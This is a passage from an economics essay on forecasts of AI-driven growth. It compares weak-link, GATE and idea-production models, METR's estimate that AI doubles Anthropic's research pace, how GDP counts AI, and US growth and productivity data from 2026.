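The same model, with the same weak links and the same σ, therefore produces both an official forecaster's growth rate and one in the middle of Amodei's range, depending on how fast machines improve. The dates in the fast case are not reliable as a forecast, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, faster than the economy's actual trend. The 13% is better read as growth about twenty years after machines everywhere start to improve like computers.

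Growth in the very long run depends on whether any weak links are permanent. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their work, whereas growth explodes if machines eventually do everything. In the slow case, the growth figures for these two futures would be indistinguishable for about 75 years. In the fast case, income in the March version of the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the equations have stopped describing a real economy, but the result shows how much growth depends on the last few tasks.

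### Coey's objection

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) accepts the model as a way of measuring past automation but doubts that it is very informative about AI. The model's building blocks would have been familiar to economists ten years earlier, and its numbers come from decades when no machine could learn a wide range of jobs. Coey argues that AI may change some of the quantities the model treats as fixed.

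Coey suggests that firms will aim their research at the weak links. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but in practice a company could earn a great deal by automating the one expensive step left in a process. He is surely right about the incentive. But Clancy had already given the best reply, which is that firms had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century and responded to it, yet growth stayed near 2%. Coey's argument therefore also requires that AI make the research much more likely to succeed.

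Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, as a kind of labour that investment can increase. This alone would change less than it seems to, because the model already lets machines replace people perfectly at any task they can do well and cheaply enough, and a digital worker is such a machine. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they became good at the remaining tasks sooner than earlier machines did, which depends on how general AI is.

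His point about people and machines working together is stronger. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, so a better computer never makes a person better at a task that still needs a human. But an electrician who photographs a fuse box and gets an accurate diagnosis from AI does the weak-link task faster. If AI helps with most of the work it can't take over, the weak links improve and the limit they set keeps rising.

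Coey was criticising the January version, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been with constant growth. Eighteen days after his post, Jones and Tonetti released a version that added the computer-industry case. This version addresses part of his complaint by allowing for AI as a break with the past. It doesn't include separate research on weak links, AI that improves itself, or people and machines sharing a task. Coey concedes that suggesting changes to a model is much easier than building a better one.

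Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further than Coey. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against Jones's 13%, and attributes nearly all of the difference to a prediction that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Once people are no longer the weak links, a low σ between human tasks and machine tasks no longer matters. The prediction about robots is bold, and the post supports it mainly by extending AI's progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones. But the post is right to focus on when the remaining tasks will be automated, because in these models, leaving a few percent of tasks unautomated for decades makes more difference than any plausible change in σ.

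### GATE and the case for explosive growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents a model that connects the computing behind AI with the wider economy. In the model, more investment buys more chips and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks. The number of AI workers can then grow as fast as the supply of computing.

GATE also has weak links, but they hold growth back much less. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks.

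Part of the explanation is that GATE's default settings correspond to a σ of about 0.61, roughly twice the figure that Jones and Tonetti use. But even with that σ, if 30% of tasks became free, output could rise only about 2.5-fold under the ceiling formula, which is five years of growth at 20%. With σ at 0.3, output would reach its ceiling in less than three years at that rate. The economy therefore couldn't keep growing at 20% if automation stayed at 30%. GATE's growth is high because automation passes 30% quickly and continues to much higher levels.

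Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions:

- AI developers capture only part of the value they create, so they invest less.
- Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three switched on, growth is 12% a year at 40% automation, and explosive growth still arrives at around full automation. The assumption that everybody adjusts smoothly therefore does not by itself explain the acceleration.

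GATE's investment figures are a reason to doubt the fast growth it forecasts. Under its default settings, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. The first two frictions reduce this only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho say they don't fully understand the gap between these figures and actual investment. They also consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. GATE leaves out the slow spread of technology, which doesn't matter if adoption is instant. It also leaves out the robots needed to automate physical work, which would matter even then. But it leaves out TFP growth too, and including that would make its forecasts even faster.

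Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the broader case for explosive growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. Their simplest argument is that AI would let investment buy more labor. They estimate that enough computing to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker. If AI software used that computing as efficiently as the brain does, and could do an average American worker's job, the economy could grow by 30% a year without further improvements in technology by investing 20% of its output, a normal investment rate for Western countries.

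They also review nine objections and find none of them decisive. They take regulation seriously, but think blocking explosive growth for long would generally require lasting cooperation between countries. They say objections about land, energy or physical limits rarely come with numbers. A shortage may well slow growth, but they think anyone who raises one should be able to estimate whether it would cap growth at 5% or 50%. Even so, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at only about even by the end of the century.

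That estimate is consistent with a forecast of modest growth until 2040. Erdil and Besiroglu mostly study what happens once AI can do nearly everything, while Jones and Tonetti mostly study how long it takes to reach that point. Both pairs find that growth can explode once machines do all the work.

### The five assumptions of Moll and Imas

Moll and Imas accept this theory too. They point out that a slightly extended version of a model from undergraduate courses produces a growth explosion with innocent-looking inputs. Their objection is that in practice all of the following would have to hold for double-digit growth:

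1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Besiroglu's point that a general system could take over many tasks at once is a good answer to doubts about speed and reach. But even if firms adopted such a system immediately, it might not be able to do the physical work in warehouses, kitchens and building sites, which are part of "the whole economy". A system can meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI while working only through a computer. AGI in that sense can arrive without making the first assumption true, whereas the arrival of AI and robots that can do any job would settle most of the disagreement.

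The assumption about spending is Baumol's effect again. Moll and Imas list three kinds of things on which people might spend more as AI makes everything else cheap: messy jobs, relational goods and scarce physical inputs. Whether messy jobs, which mix many tasks in unpredictable ways, hold back growth depends on AI's abilities. An AI that can't cope with a chaotic hospital ward isn't yet general in the sense most company leaders mean.

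Relational goods are those that people value because a person provides them, such as a live performance or perhaps a child's teacher. Better AI doesn't change this, since customers could prefer a person even if a machine did the job perfectly. But suppose that such goods make up 5% of today's spending, that AI makes everything else free, and that displaced workers can move into providing them. With σ at 0.3, output could still rise 72-fold, enough for more than forty years of growth at 10%. Relational goods would prevent double-digit growth in the next fifteen years only if they made up a much larger part of the economy.

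Scarce physical inputs are more of a threat, because displaced workers can move into other jobs, such as care work, but can't substitute for land or copper. If land and natural resources start at 5% of spending (an assumption for illustration) and everything else becomes free, output could rise only 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3, or 20-fold with σ at 0.5. Even a 3.6-fold rise would allow about thirteen years of growth at 10%, and people can find ways to use less land or metal for each unit of output. Physical scarcity is therefore more likely to end a period of very fast growth than to prevent one. But new mines and power stations take years to build, which could slow growth long before the economy got near such a limit.

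The third assumption is that customers and investors will buy what AI adds to output. The economist Diane Coyle objects in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that nearly all studies of AI examine how much more the economy could produce and few examine what people would want the extra output for. Part of the answer is that every dollar of output is also a dollar of income for somebody. Owners of AI who don't want to consume more can invest, and orders for data centres, power stations and robots count as demand. But investors will keep placing those orders only as long as they expect someone to buy what the new capital will eventually produce.

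Growth also depends on how much people save. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gives one rate or the other depending on how saving responds to automation. No improvement in AI would settle which rate is right, because that depends on what people do with their income.

Weak links make cyber incidents more dangerous. In a working paper with the same title as the talk, Jones argues that damage to one link can be very costly when a chain is only as strong as its weakest part, and gives an attack on the financial system as an example. But double-digit growth is possible even with some attacks. If an attack destroyed 3% of a year's output in an economy growing at 10%, growth would fall to about 7% that year and rebound the next. Attacks would keep growth in single digits only if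 the damage grew year after year or made firms afraid to use AI for important work. More capable AI helps both attackers and defenders, so we can't infer much from a date for AGI about which of them will gain more.

The last assumption, about automated research, seems the least necessary. GATE produces growth above 20% with no improvement in TFP, and the calculation with $15,000 AI workers doesn't assume any either. Faster research would make rapid growth easier to sustain, but growth in these models can reach double digits for a while without it.

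The five assumptions are also not independent. An AI general enough to automate the whole economy would also handle most messy jobs and much of the research, so accepting the first assumption means accepting much of the second and fifth. The investment and spending problems would remain. Moll and Imas don't offer their baseline of 4–5% as a forecast, and they call the uncertainty enormous, although Moll has also bet money against explosive growth by 2033.

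The ceiling formula can turn their dispute with the company leaders into a question about how much work AI would have to do. Suppose the economy would grow at 2% a year without AI. Fifteen years of growth averaging 4.5% would make it 1.4 times as large as it would have been without AI, and growth averaging 10% would make it 3.1 times as large. The table shows the smallest share of spending that AI would have to make free for each growth rate to be possible.

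| Average growth over 15 years | Displaced workers | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | move to other tasks | 22% | 17% | 13% |
| 4.5% | don't work | 57% | 30% | 21% |
| 10% | move to other tasks | 55% | 43% | 36% |
| 10% | don't work | 93% | 68% | 52% |

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work AI could do through a computer accounts for a third of GDP. If so, making all of it free within fifteen years could raise growth above 4.5%, provided that displaced workers find other jobs. Even with GATE's higher σ, growth would not quite reach 10%. For growth to average 10% or more over that period, AI would also have to do a good deal of physical work, or make people much more productive at the work it left to them.

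## Whether AI that does research raises the growth rate

The work that AI can't do limits output only as long as that work stays slow and expensive. AI that does research could find ways to speed up that work and could also improve AI itself. Company leaders expect both. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

Most ten-year economic forecasts, including Acemoglu's, leave out the effects of AI doing research. They mostly count savings on existing work, which raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. In standard growth theory, income per person keeps growing only if people keep finding new ideas, so anyone who expects AI to raise growth permanently has to explain how it will affect research.

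### How research turns into growth

Economists often use an equation that Chad Jones developed in the 1990s:

growth of ideas = R^λ × A^(−β)

*R* is research input, meaning the work of researchers and their equipment. *A* is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes the economy. (A constant that sets the units is left out.)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up the discovery of ideas. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the rate of new ideas. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, doubling productivity makes the next 1% of growth eight times (2³) as hard.

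For growth to stay steady, research input has to rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty:

λ × growth of research input = β × growth of ideas

American data fit this with λ at 1 and β at about 3, because research effort has grown by roughly 3% a year since the Second World War and TFP by about 1%.

If AI doubles research input once, and research input then grows at its old rate, growth doubles at first. But the extra ideas use up the easier discoveries sooner, and growth falls back. The stock of ideas ends up about 26% larger than it would have been (2^(λ/β) = 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26).

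| Years after the doubling | Annual growth of ideas | Stock of ideas, compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | no change |
| 10 | 1.6% | +8% |
| 30 | 1.3% | +17% |
| 100 | 1.0% | +25% |
| In the very long run | 1.0% | +26% |

This is a slow but fairly large level effect. The 8% gain in the first decade is about twelve times Acemoglu's 0.66%, so leaving out research matters a great deal if AI can double it. But doubling research would mean doubling everything it needs, including laboratories and clinical trials as well as thinking.

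### When better ideas speed up research

In that example, the extra research came from outside the equation. If AI does the research, better ideas can themselves increase research input. Say that each doubling of *A* multiplies research input by 2^θ. Substituting A^θ for *R* gives:

growth of ideas = A^(λθ) × A^(−β) = A^(λθ − β)

If λθ is smaller than β, growth slows as ideas accumulate. If the two are equal, growth is steady. If λθ is larger, every improvement makes the next one come faster, and growth accelerates.

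AI software is the simplest case. When its efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so θ is 1 and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, in the usual model, past growth rates show whether this condition holds. By the steady-growth equation, λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research input. If efficiency had tripled every year while research input doubled, for example, λ/β would be about 1.6, and fully automated software research would accelerate. For the economy as a whole, λ/β is about a third.

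Epoch AI also gives a reason to distrust this test. In the past, research teams grew slowly enough to learn how to divide their work. If AI suddenly multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand, many might have nothing useful to do until others finished earlier steps. The λ that applied to gradual growth would then be too high for the sudden increase.

The wider economy has a second loop, because better ideas raise output and output pays for research. Suppose machines do all research, but people still earn 60% of the income from producing everything else. Doubling *A* doubles output directly, and once the extra output has paid for more capital, output reaches 3.2 times its original level (2^(1/0.6)). If research gets a fixed share of output, research input also rises 3.2-fold. That is less than the eightfold rise needed to keep growth steady, so growth doesn't accelerate.

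Growth would still be faster than it is now. Korinek and colleagues assume that research's share of GDP rises by 2.8% a year and the labour force grows by 0.3%. With those figures, steady TFP growth *g* must satisfy:

3*g* = 3.1% + *g*/0.6

so *g* is about 2.3%, which means GDP growth of a little over 4% a year. Automating all research would thus roughly double growth, to about the baseline that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, without an explosion.

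Automating production as well changes the result. If people earned only 20% of income, each doubling of *A* would eventually raise output 32-fold, more than the eightfold rise that research needs, and growth would accelerate. With λ at 1 and β at 3, this happens whenever labour's share of income is below one third. Aghion, Jones and Jones derived a more general version of this condition in 2019, under which growth can explode even though people still do part of the work.

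Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), the main review of this literature, reaches a similar conclusion. It distinguishes capital that can "self-replicate", because machines make more machines, from capital that can "self-improve", because machines do research. In a revised version, they find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

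*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about research because it divides research into fields that help each other. If β is 1.5 for both software and chips, doubling the efficiency of software doubles the number of AI researchers but makes further software progress 2.8 times as hard, so software research on its own slows down. The same is true of chips. But if both double, the number of AI researchers quadruples while progress in each field becomes only 2.8 times as hard, so growth in both accelerates.

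Davidson and colleagues add the loop through output and find that growth becomes explosive when all the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other fields leads within six years to a singularity, where growth in the equations becomes infinite. They call the simulation simple, and it starts from fully automated software research, which doesn't exist yet. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over research tasks fast enough. Jones's simulations of production also depend on automation being fast enough, so people who doubt that it will be have no reason to accept either result.

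### Why the Anthropic Institute's model finds a small effect

The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios include faster innovation, but this adds almost nothing to growth before 2030. AI makes the stock of ideas in 2030 only 0.61% larger than it would otherwise have been in the extreme scenario, 0.20% larger in the substantial one, and 0.07% larger in the modest one.

The effect is small partly because of how AI enters the research equation. Korinek and colleagues assume that research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI increases research input only by as much as it increases GDP, which is 32% by 2030 in the extreme scenario. With their λ/β of about 0.35, that would eventually make the stock of ideas only about 10% larger (1.32^0.35). Most of the GDP gain comes after 2027, so the extra research has very little time to add to the stock of ideas by 2030.

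Under the same equation, the stock of ideas would be about 5% larger by 2030 if AI doubled research input from mid-2026, and more than a third larger if AI increased it tenfold. The small effect therefore follows mainly from the assumption about research input, and it is evidence that automated research won't matter only if one accepts that assumption.

Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound. In their Anthropic model, new ideas make people more productive but never help AI take over more tasks, so the main feedback loop is missing. The model doesn't calculate any gains from AI improving itself, which are already included in its assumptions about how capable AI will be in 2030. Jones and Korinek, who both worked on the model, also worked on the papers about explosive growth, Jones with Aghion and Korinek with Davidson. The results are consistent because the Anthropic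 model covers less than four years and leaves out the feedback loops that produce explosive growth.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's models seem to be improving faster because of AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff working at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

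The estimate uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4.

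*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and that its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If 80% is right, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

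Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The company has a commercial interest in secrecy, but it had little reason to encourage a high estimate, since its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of research. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had not yet done so. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future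 models.

Anthropic's own measures are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also describes a test of research judgement, in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This test is probably more relevant to research than the share of code Claude writes. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and AI couldn't help with the other half, even instant coding would only double the pace. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, also treats the work other than coding as the bottleneck when he estimates how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers.

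Some readers of METR's assessment expect the acceleration to continue. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

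That is a reason to take the extrapolation seriously, but a doubled pace doesn't by itself show that the acceleration will compound. In the table above, a one-time rise in research input also doubles growth at first, but growth then fades. The acceleration will compound only if each generation of AI speeds up research more than the rising difficulty slows it. If progress at Anthropic reaches three or four times the old pace during 2027 without a matching increase in staff and computing power, the case for compounding will be much stronger.

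### From AI research to the wider economy

AI research is unusually easy to speed up because many experiments run entirely on computers and researchers can quickly check on a benchmark whether an idea worked. But a new drug or battery has to work in the physical world, and someone has to manufacture it. AI development also depends on physical equipment. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI improves itself without people and only computing power limits the pace, but more computing power requires chip factories and power stations.

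If AI can't shorten some of the steps in a project, the most it can speed up the whole is:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that AI can't shorten

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, three for discovery and seven for trials. Instant discovery would make the project only 1.4 times as fast. The tenfold acceleration that Amodei predicts for biology would require trials to take no more than a year. He argues in the same essay that trials take so long partly because most drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug would need less testing. That is plausible for some diseases, but researchers testing a drug meant to slow ageing would still have to wait for people to age.

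Slow trials delay discoveries but don't necessarily reduce their number. If AI doubled the number of good drugs entering trials each year, twice as many would come out seven years later, provided there were enough patients, doctors and money to test them. Growth would eventually benefit almost as much as it would without the delay, but most of the gain would come too late to appear in a ten-year forecast.

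Faster AI development affects the economy by bringing forward the date when AI can do a given kind of work. At twice the old pace, six years of progress takes three. But faster AI development doesn't make a hospital or factory reorganise twice as fast, so METR's findings support company leaders' early dates for AGI more than their growth forecasts.

The feedback loops also run at different speeds. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the loop in AI algorithms might take only months, while others could take 5 to 20 years. If Clark is right that AI will be improving itself by 2028, the slower loops would transform the economy between about 2033 and 2048. Acemoglu could therefore be right to leave research out of his ten-year estimate even if automated research later raises growth far above 2%.

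## What GDP counts and what it shows so far

Recorded GDP will eventually provide an imperfect test of both sides' growth forecasts. AI can make people better off without raising GDP, and building data centres raises GDP before AI has made anyone more productive.

### Free legal advice in the national accounts

Suppose a tenant pays a lawyer $300 to check a lease. GDP includes the whole fee because it is final spending by a household, unlike the pump maker's legal fee, which was an intermediate input. The next year, the tenant asks a free chatbot instead and gets an equally good answer. The effect on GDP depends on what the tenant does with the $300 and what the lawyer does with the freed time.

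| | What the tenant gets | GDP recorded | Value at the original prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant hires the lawyer | advice | $300 | $300 |
| The tenant uses the chatbot and saves the money; the lawyer has no other work | advice | $0 | $300 |
| The tenant uses the chatbot and spends the money on restaurant meals; the lawyer's time goes into other paid work | advice and meals | $300 | $600 |

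Suppose a tenant gets legal advice from a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300 for it. If the lawyer stays idle, GDP falls by $300, although the tenant is just as well advised. If the lawyer finds other work and the tenant spends the $300 on something else, GDP doesn't change, although the tenant now gets both the advice and $300 worth of something else. Statisticians could record this gain by treating the chatbot's answer as the same service at a price of zero. Measured prices would then fall, and GDP adjusted for inflation would be higher. In practice, the price index for legal services tracks what lawyers charge, so the switch is recorded as people buying less legal advice.

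Most people who ask a chatbot about a lease would never have hired a lawyer. Their gain doesn't add to GDP, just as cooking at home doesn't. Some countries publish separate accounts for unpaid housework, but Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that these accounts value the work by the hours spent on it. By that method, an AI that halves the time a family spends on paperwork would also halve the paperwork's recorded value.

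Improvements in quality are also easy to miss. When a software company adds AI features to a product without changing its price, customers get more for their money, but measured output rises only if statisticians adjust the price index for the improvement. Brookings notes that software price indexes are often too coarse to capture such changes.

GDP also leaves out some of AI's harms, including the privacy people lose and much of the damage from cyberattacks. Some work that firms pay for mostly cancels out. An article in the Gulf Times gives the example of marketing departments that all use AI to target the same customers, which benefits neither the customers nor GDP.

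### What AI is worth to its users

Economists value free services by estimating consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained $97 billion in surplus from generative AI in 2024. American revenue from the same tools was about $7 billion. Slides by Collis show that the $97 billion comes from multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months.

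The monthly value comes from surveys. The latest ones, described in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), offer each person one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. The share who refuse at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* adds a survey from July 2026.

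| Estimate | Average value per user per month | Median | Users | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | – | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | about $3 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | about $11 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly lower than in March | – | higher than in March | $183 billion |

The average is more than ten times the median because a few people value AI very highly. In March 2026, 12% of those surveyed refused to go a month without AI tools, even for $500. The calculation counts them at $500 each, so they account for about $60 of the $124.50. The estimate is far too low if they would have accepted only $2,000, and too high if they refused because the offer was hypothetical. Half of users would have given up every AI tool for the month for about $11 or less, so most people found AI convenient but did not yet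 depend on it.

The latest total equals about 0.6% of American GDP, and the $67 billion increase over the year to July 2026 equals about 0.2%. Even these figures overstate AI's relative size a little. Nearly half of the users surveyed in March use AI for work, so GDP may already include some of the value they report, through their pay. GDP also leaves out the surplus from everything else people buy, so adding it only for AI makes AI look larger relative to the rest of the economy than it is.

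### Data centres and imported chips

Building a data centre counts as investment, which is part of GDP from the day the work is done. An idle data centre therefore adds as much to GDP in the year it is built as a busy one.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that one gigawatt of AI computing costs about $41 billion, and that spending on building AI computing capacity in the United States will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took. Capital investment by five American technology companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, and he expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026.

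Much of this spending doesn't add to American GDP, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports, which are other countries' output. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on foreign chips and servers, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $75 million, and GDP rises by $25 million.

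In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates the effect on the whole economy using the Federal Reserve's main forecasting model. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre investment exceeded its pre-boom trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of this extra investment is imported, with import shares of about 90% for computers and only 10% for construction. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP, and the figure is the same after the model allows for knock-on effects. The rise in share prices that came with the boom adds about as much again, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Together, the extra investment and the rise in share prices have raised GDP by about 0.6%.

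Both figures are effects on the level of GDP. Spread over the two years or so since the boom began in mid-2024, 0.6% is less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Continued construction at the same pace would add little further growth, because construction adds to growth only while annual spending on it is rising. Furman estimates that if data-centre investment levels off at 1.6% of GDP, its own effect will reach only 0.45% by the end of 2028. If the construction and the stock gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

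An earlier calculation by Furman made the boom look far more important. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported that without investment in data centres and information technology, the American economy would barely have grown in early 2025. But the calculation removes this spending without removing the imports that came with it, and assumes that nothing would have replaced the spending. In the Fed's model, strong demand from data centres pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment such as housing. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

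The simulations leave out AI's effect on productivity, so none of this is evidence about that effect. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### Growth and productivity in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is above the official baseline and close to the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable for the next fifteen years. But one quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and the Bureau's first estimate for the quarter, published a month earlier, was 3.4%.

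AI investment was part of the reason. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while imports of chips held growth back. Consumer spending also grew quickly, at 3.8%.

Labour productivity is a better indicator of AI's effect on work. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the whole year it rose 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), almost exactly the average since 1947.

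Economists have argued all year about whether AI is affecting these numbers. In February, Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the effect was finally visible. Officials had just cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output seemed to be growing strongly. That suggested each worker was producing more than previously thought, and he estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Alex Imas came round to a similar view in March, writing in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the newest data showed signs of gains from AI.

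Part of Brynjolfsson's evidence no longer holds. He cited growth of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, as quoted in Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?*, but the chart accompanying Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, now shows 0.2%. The difference lowers output at the end of 2025 by almost 0.9%, so his productivity estimate must fall unless hours worked turn out to have been lower too.

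Looking at the same data, the economist Torsten Slok found no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms (Fortune, 2026). Economists at the Federal Reserve are closer to Slok's view than to Brynjolfsson's. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree that productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they find that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread.

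Total factor productivity gives the most reason for scepticism. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version that removes the effect of firms working their staff and equipment harder. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that this adjusted measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. A single year of this measure is unreliable, but one would expect such a gap if firms were buying a lot of equipment and pushing their staff, and not yet producing much more from the same inputs.

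The argument is hard to settle because the effect people are looking for is small. The share of American work hours that generative AI saves rose by about 0.6 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026. Even if all of that time had become output, TFP growth would have been only about 0.3 points higher. Quarterly growth since the start of 2025 has ranged from 0.1% to 4.3%, so a 0.3-point effect would be nearly impossible to see. The true effect was probably smaller still. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found that the gains executives perceive are larger than the gains in their firms' measured results. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed, quoted in Fortune (2026), compare the present with the mid-1990s, when the productivity boom from computers had begun but was not yet visible in the data.

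### AI's revenue and its abilities

Customer spending on AI is still a small part of the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at about $14.2 billion in 2025. That is 0.05% of American GDP, or about 0.01% of world output. Anthropic's revenue from all its customers had reached an annual rate of $9–10 billion by the end of 2025, so its total for the year was lower. The industry has grown very fast since then, and Carollo and colleagues say companies making AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

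People often divide these revenues by American GDP, which overstates their importance because the customers are all over the world. Revenue of $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of American GDP but less than 1% of world output. AI companies also pass much of their revenue on to data centre owners, so adding up everyone's revenue counts the same dollars more than once.

A broader measure is the value of the computing that AI uses. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates this from the electricity that American data centres consume and the price of renting chips. The estimate rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, or from about 0.3% to 0.7% of GDP. It includes the computing that companies use to develop new models as well as what they sell.

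AI's abilities have advanced much further than its revenue. By September 2026, AI had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven mathematical problems that carry a million-dollar prize. Such a result adds little to GDP, because the national accounts value research that a company does for itself at what it cost to produce, however important the answer. In a more ordinary case, Furman used Claude Code to work with the Fed's 284-equation model, where he would once have had help from a research assistant.

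AI has strong abilities, yet economic growth remains ordinary. This could mean that the gains will come later, that AI adds little to output even where people use it, or that it still can't do most of what jobs require.

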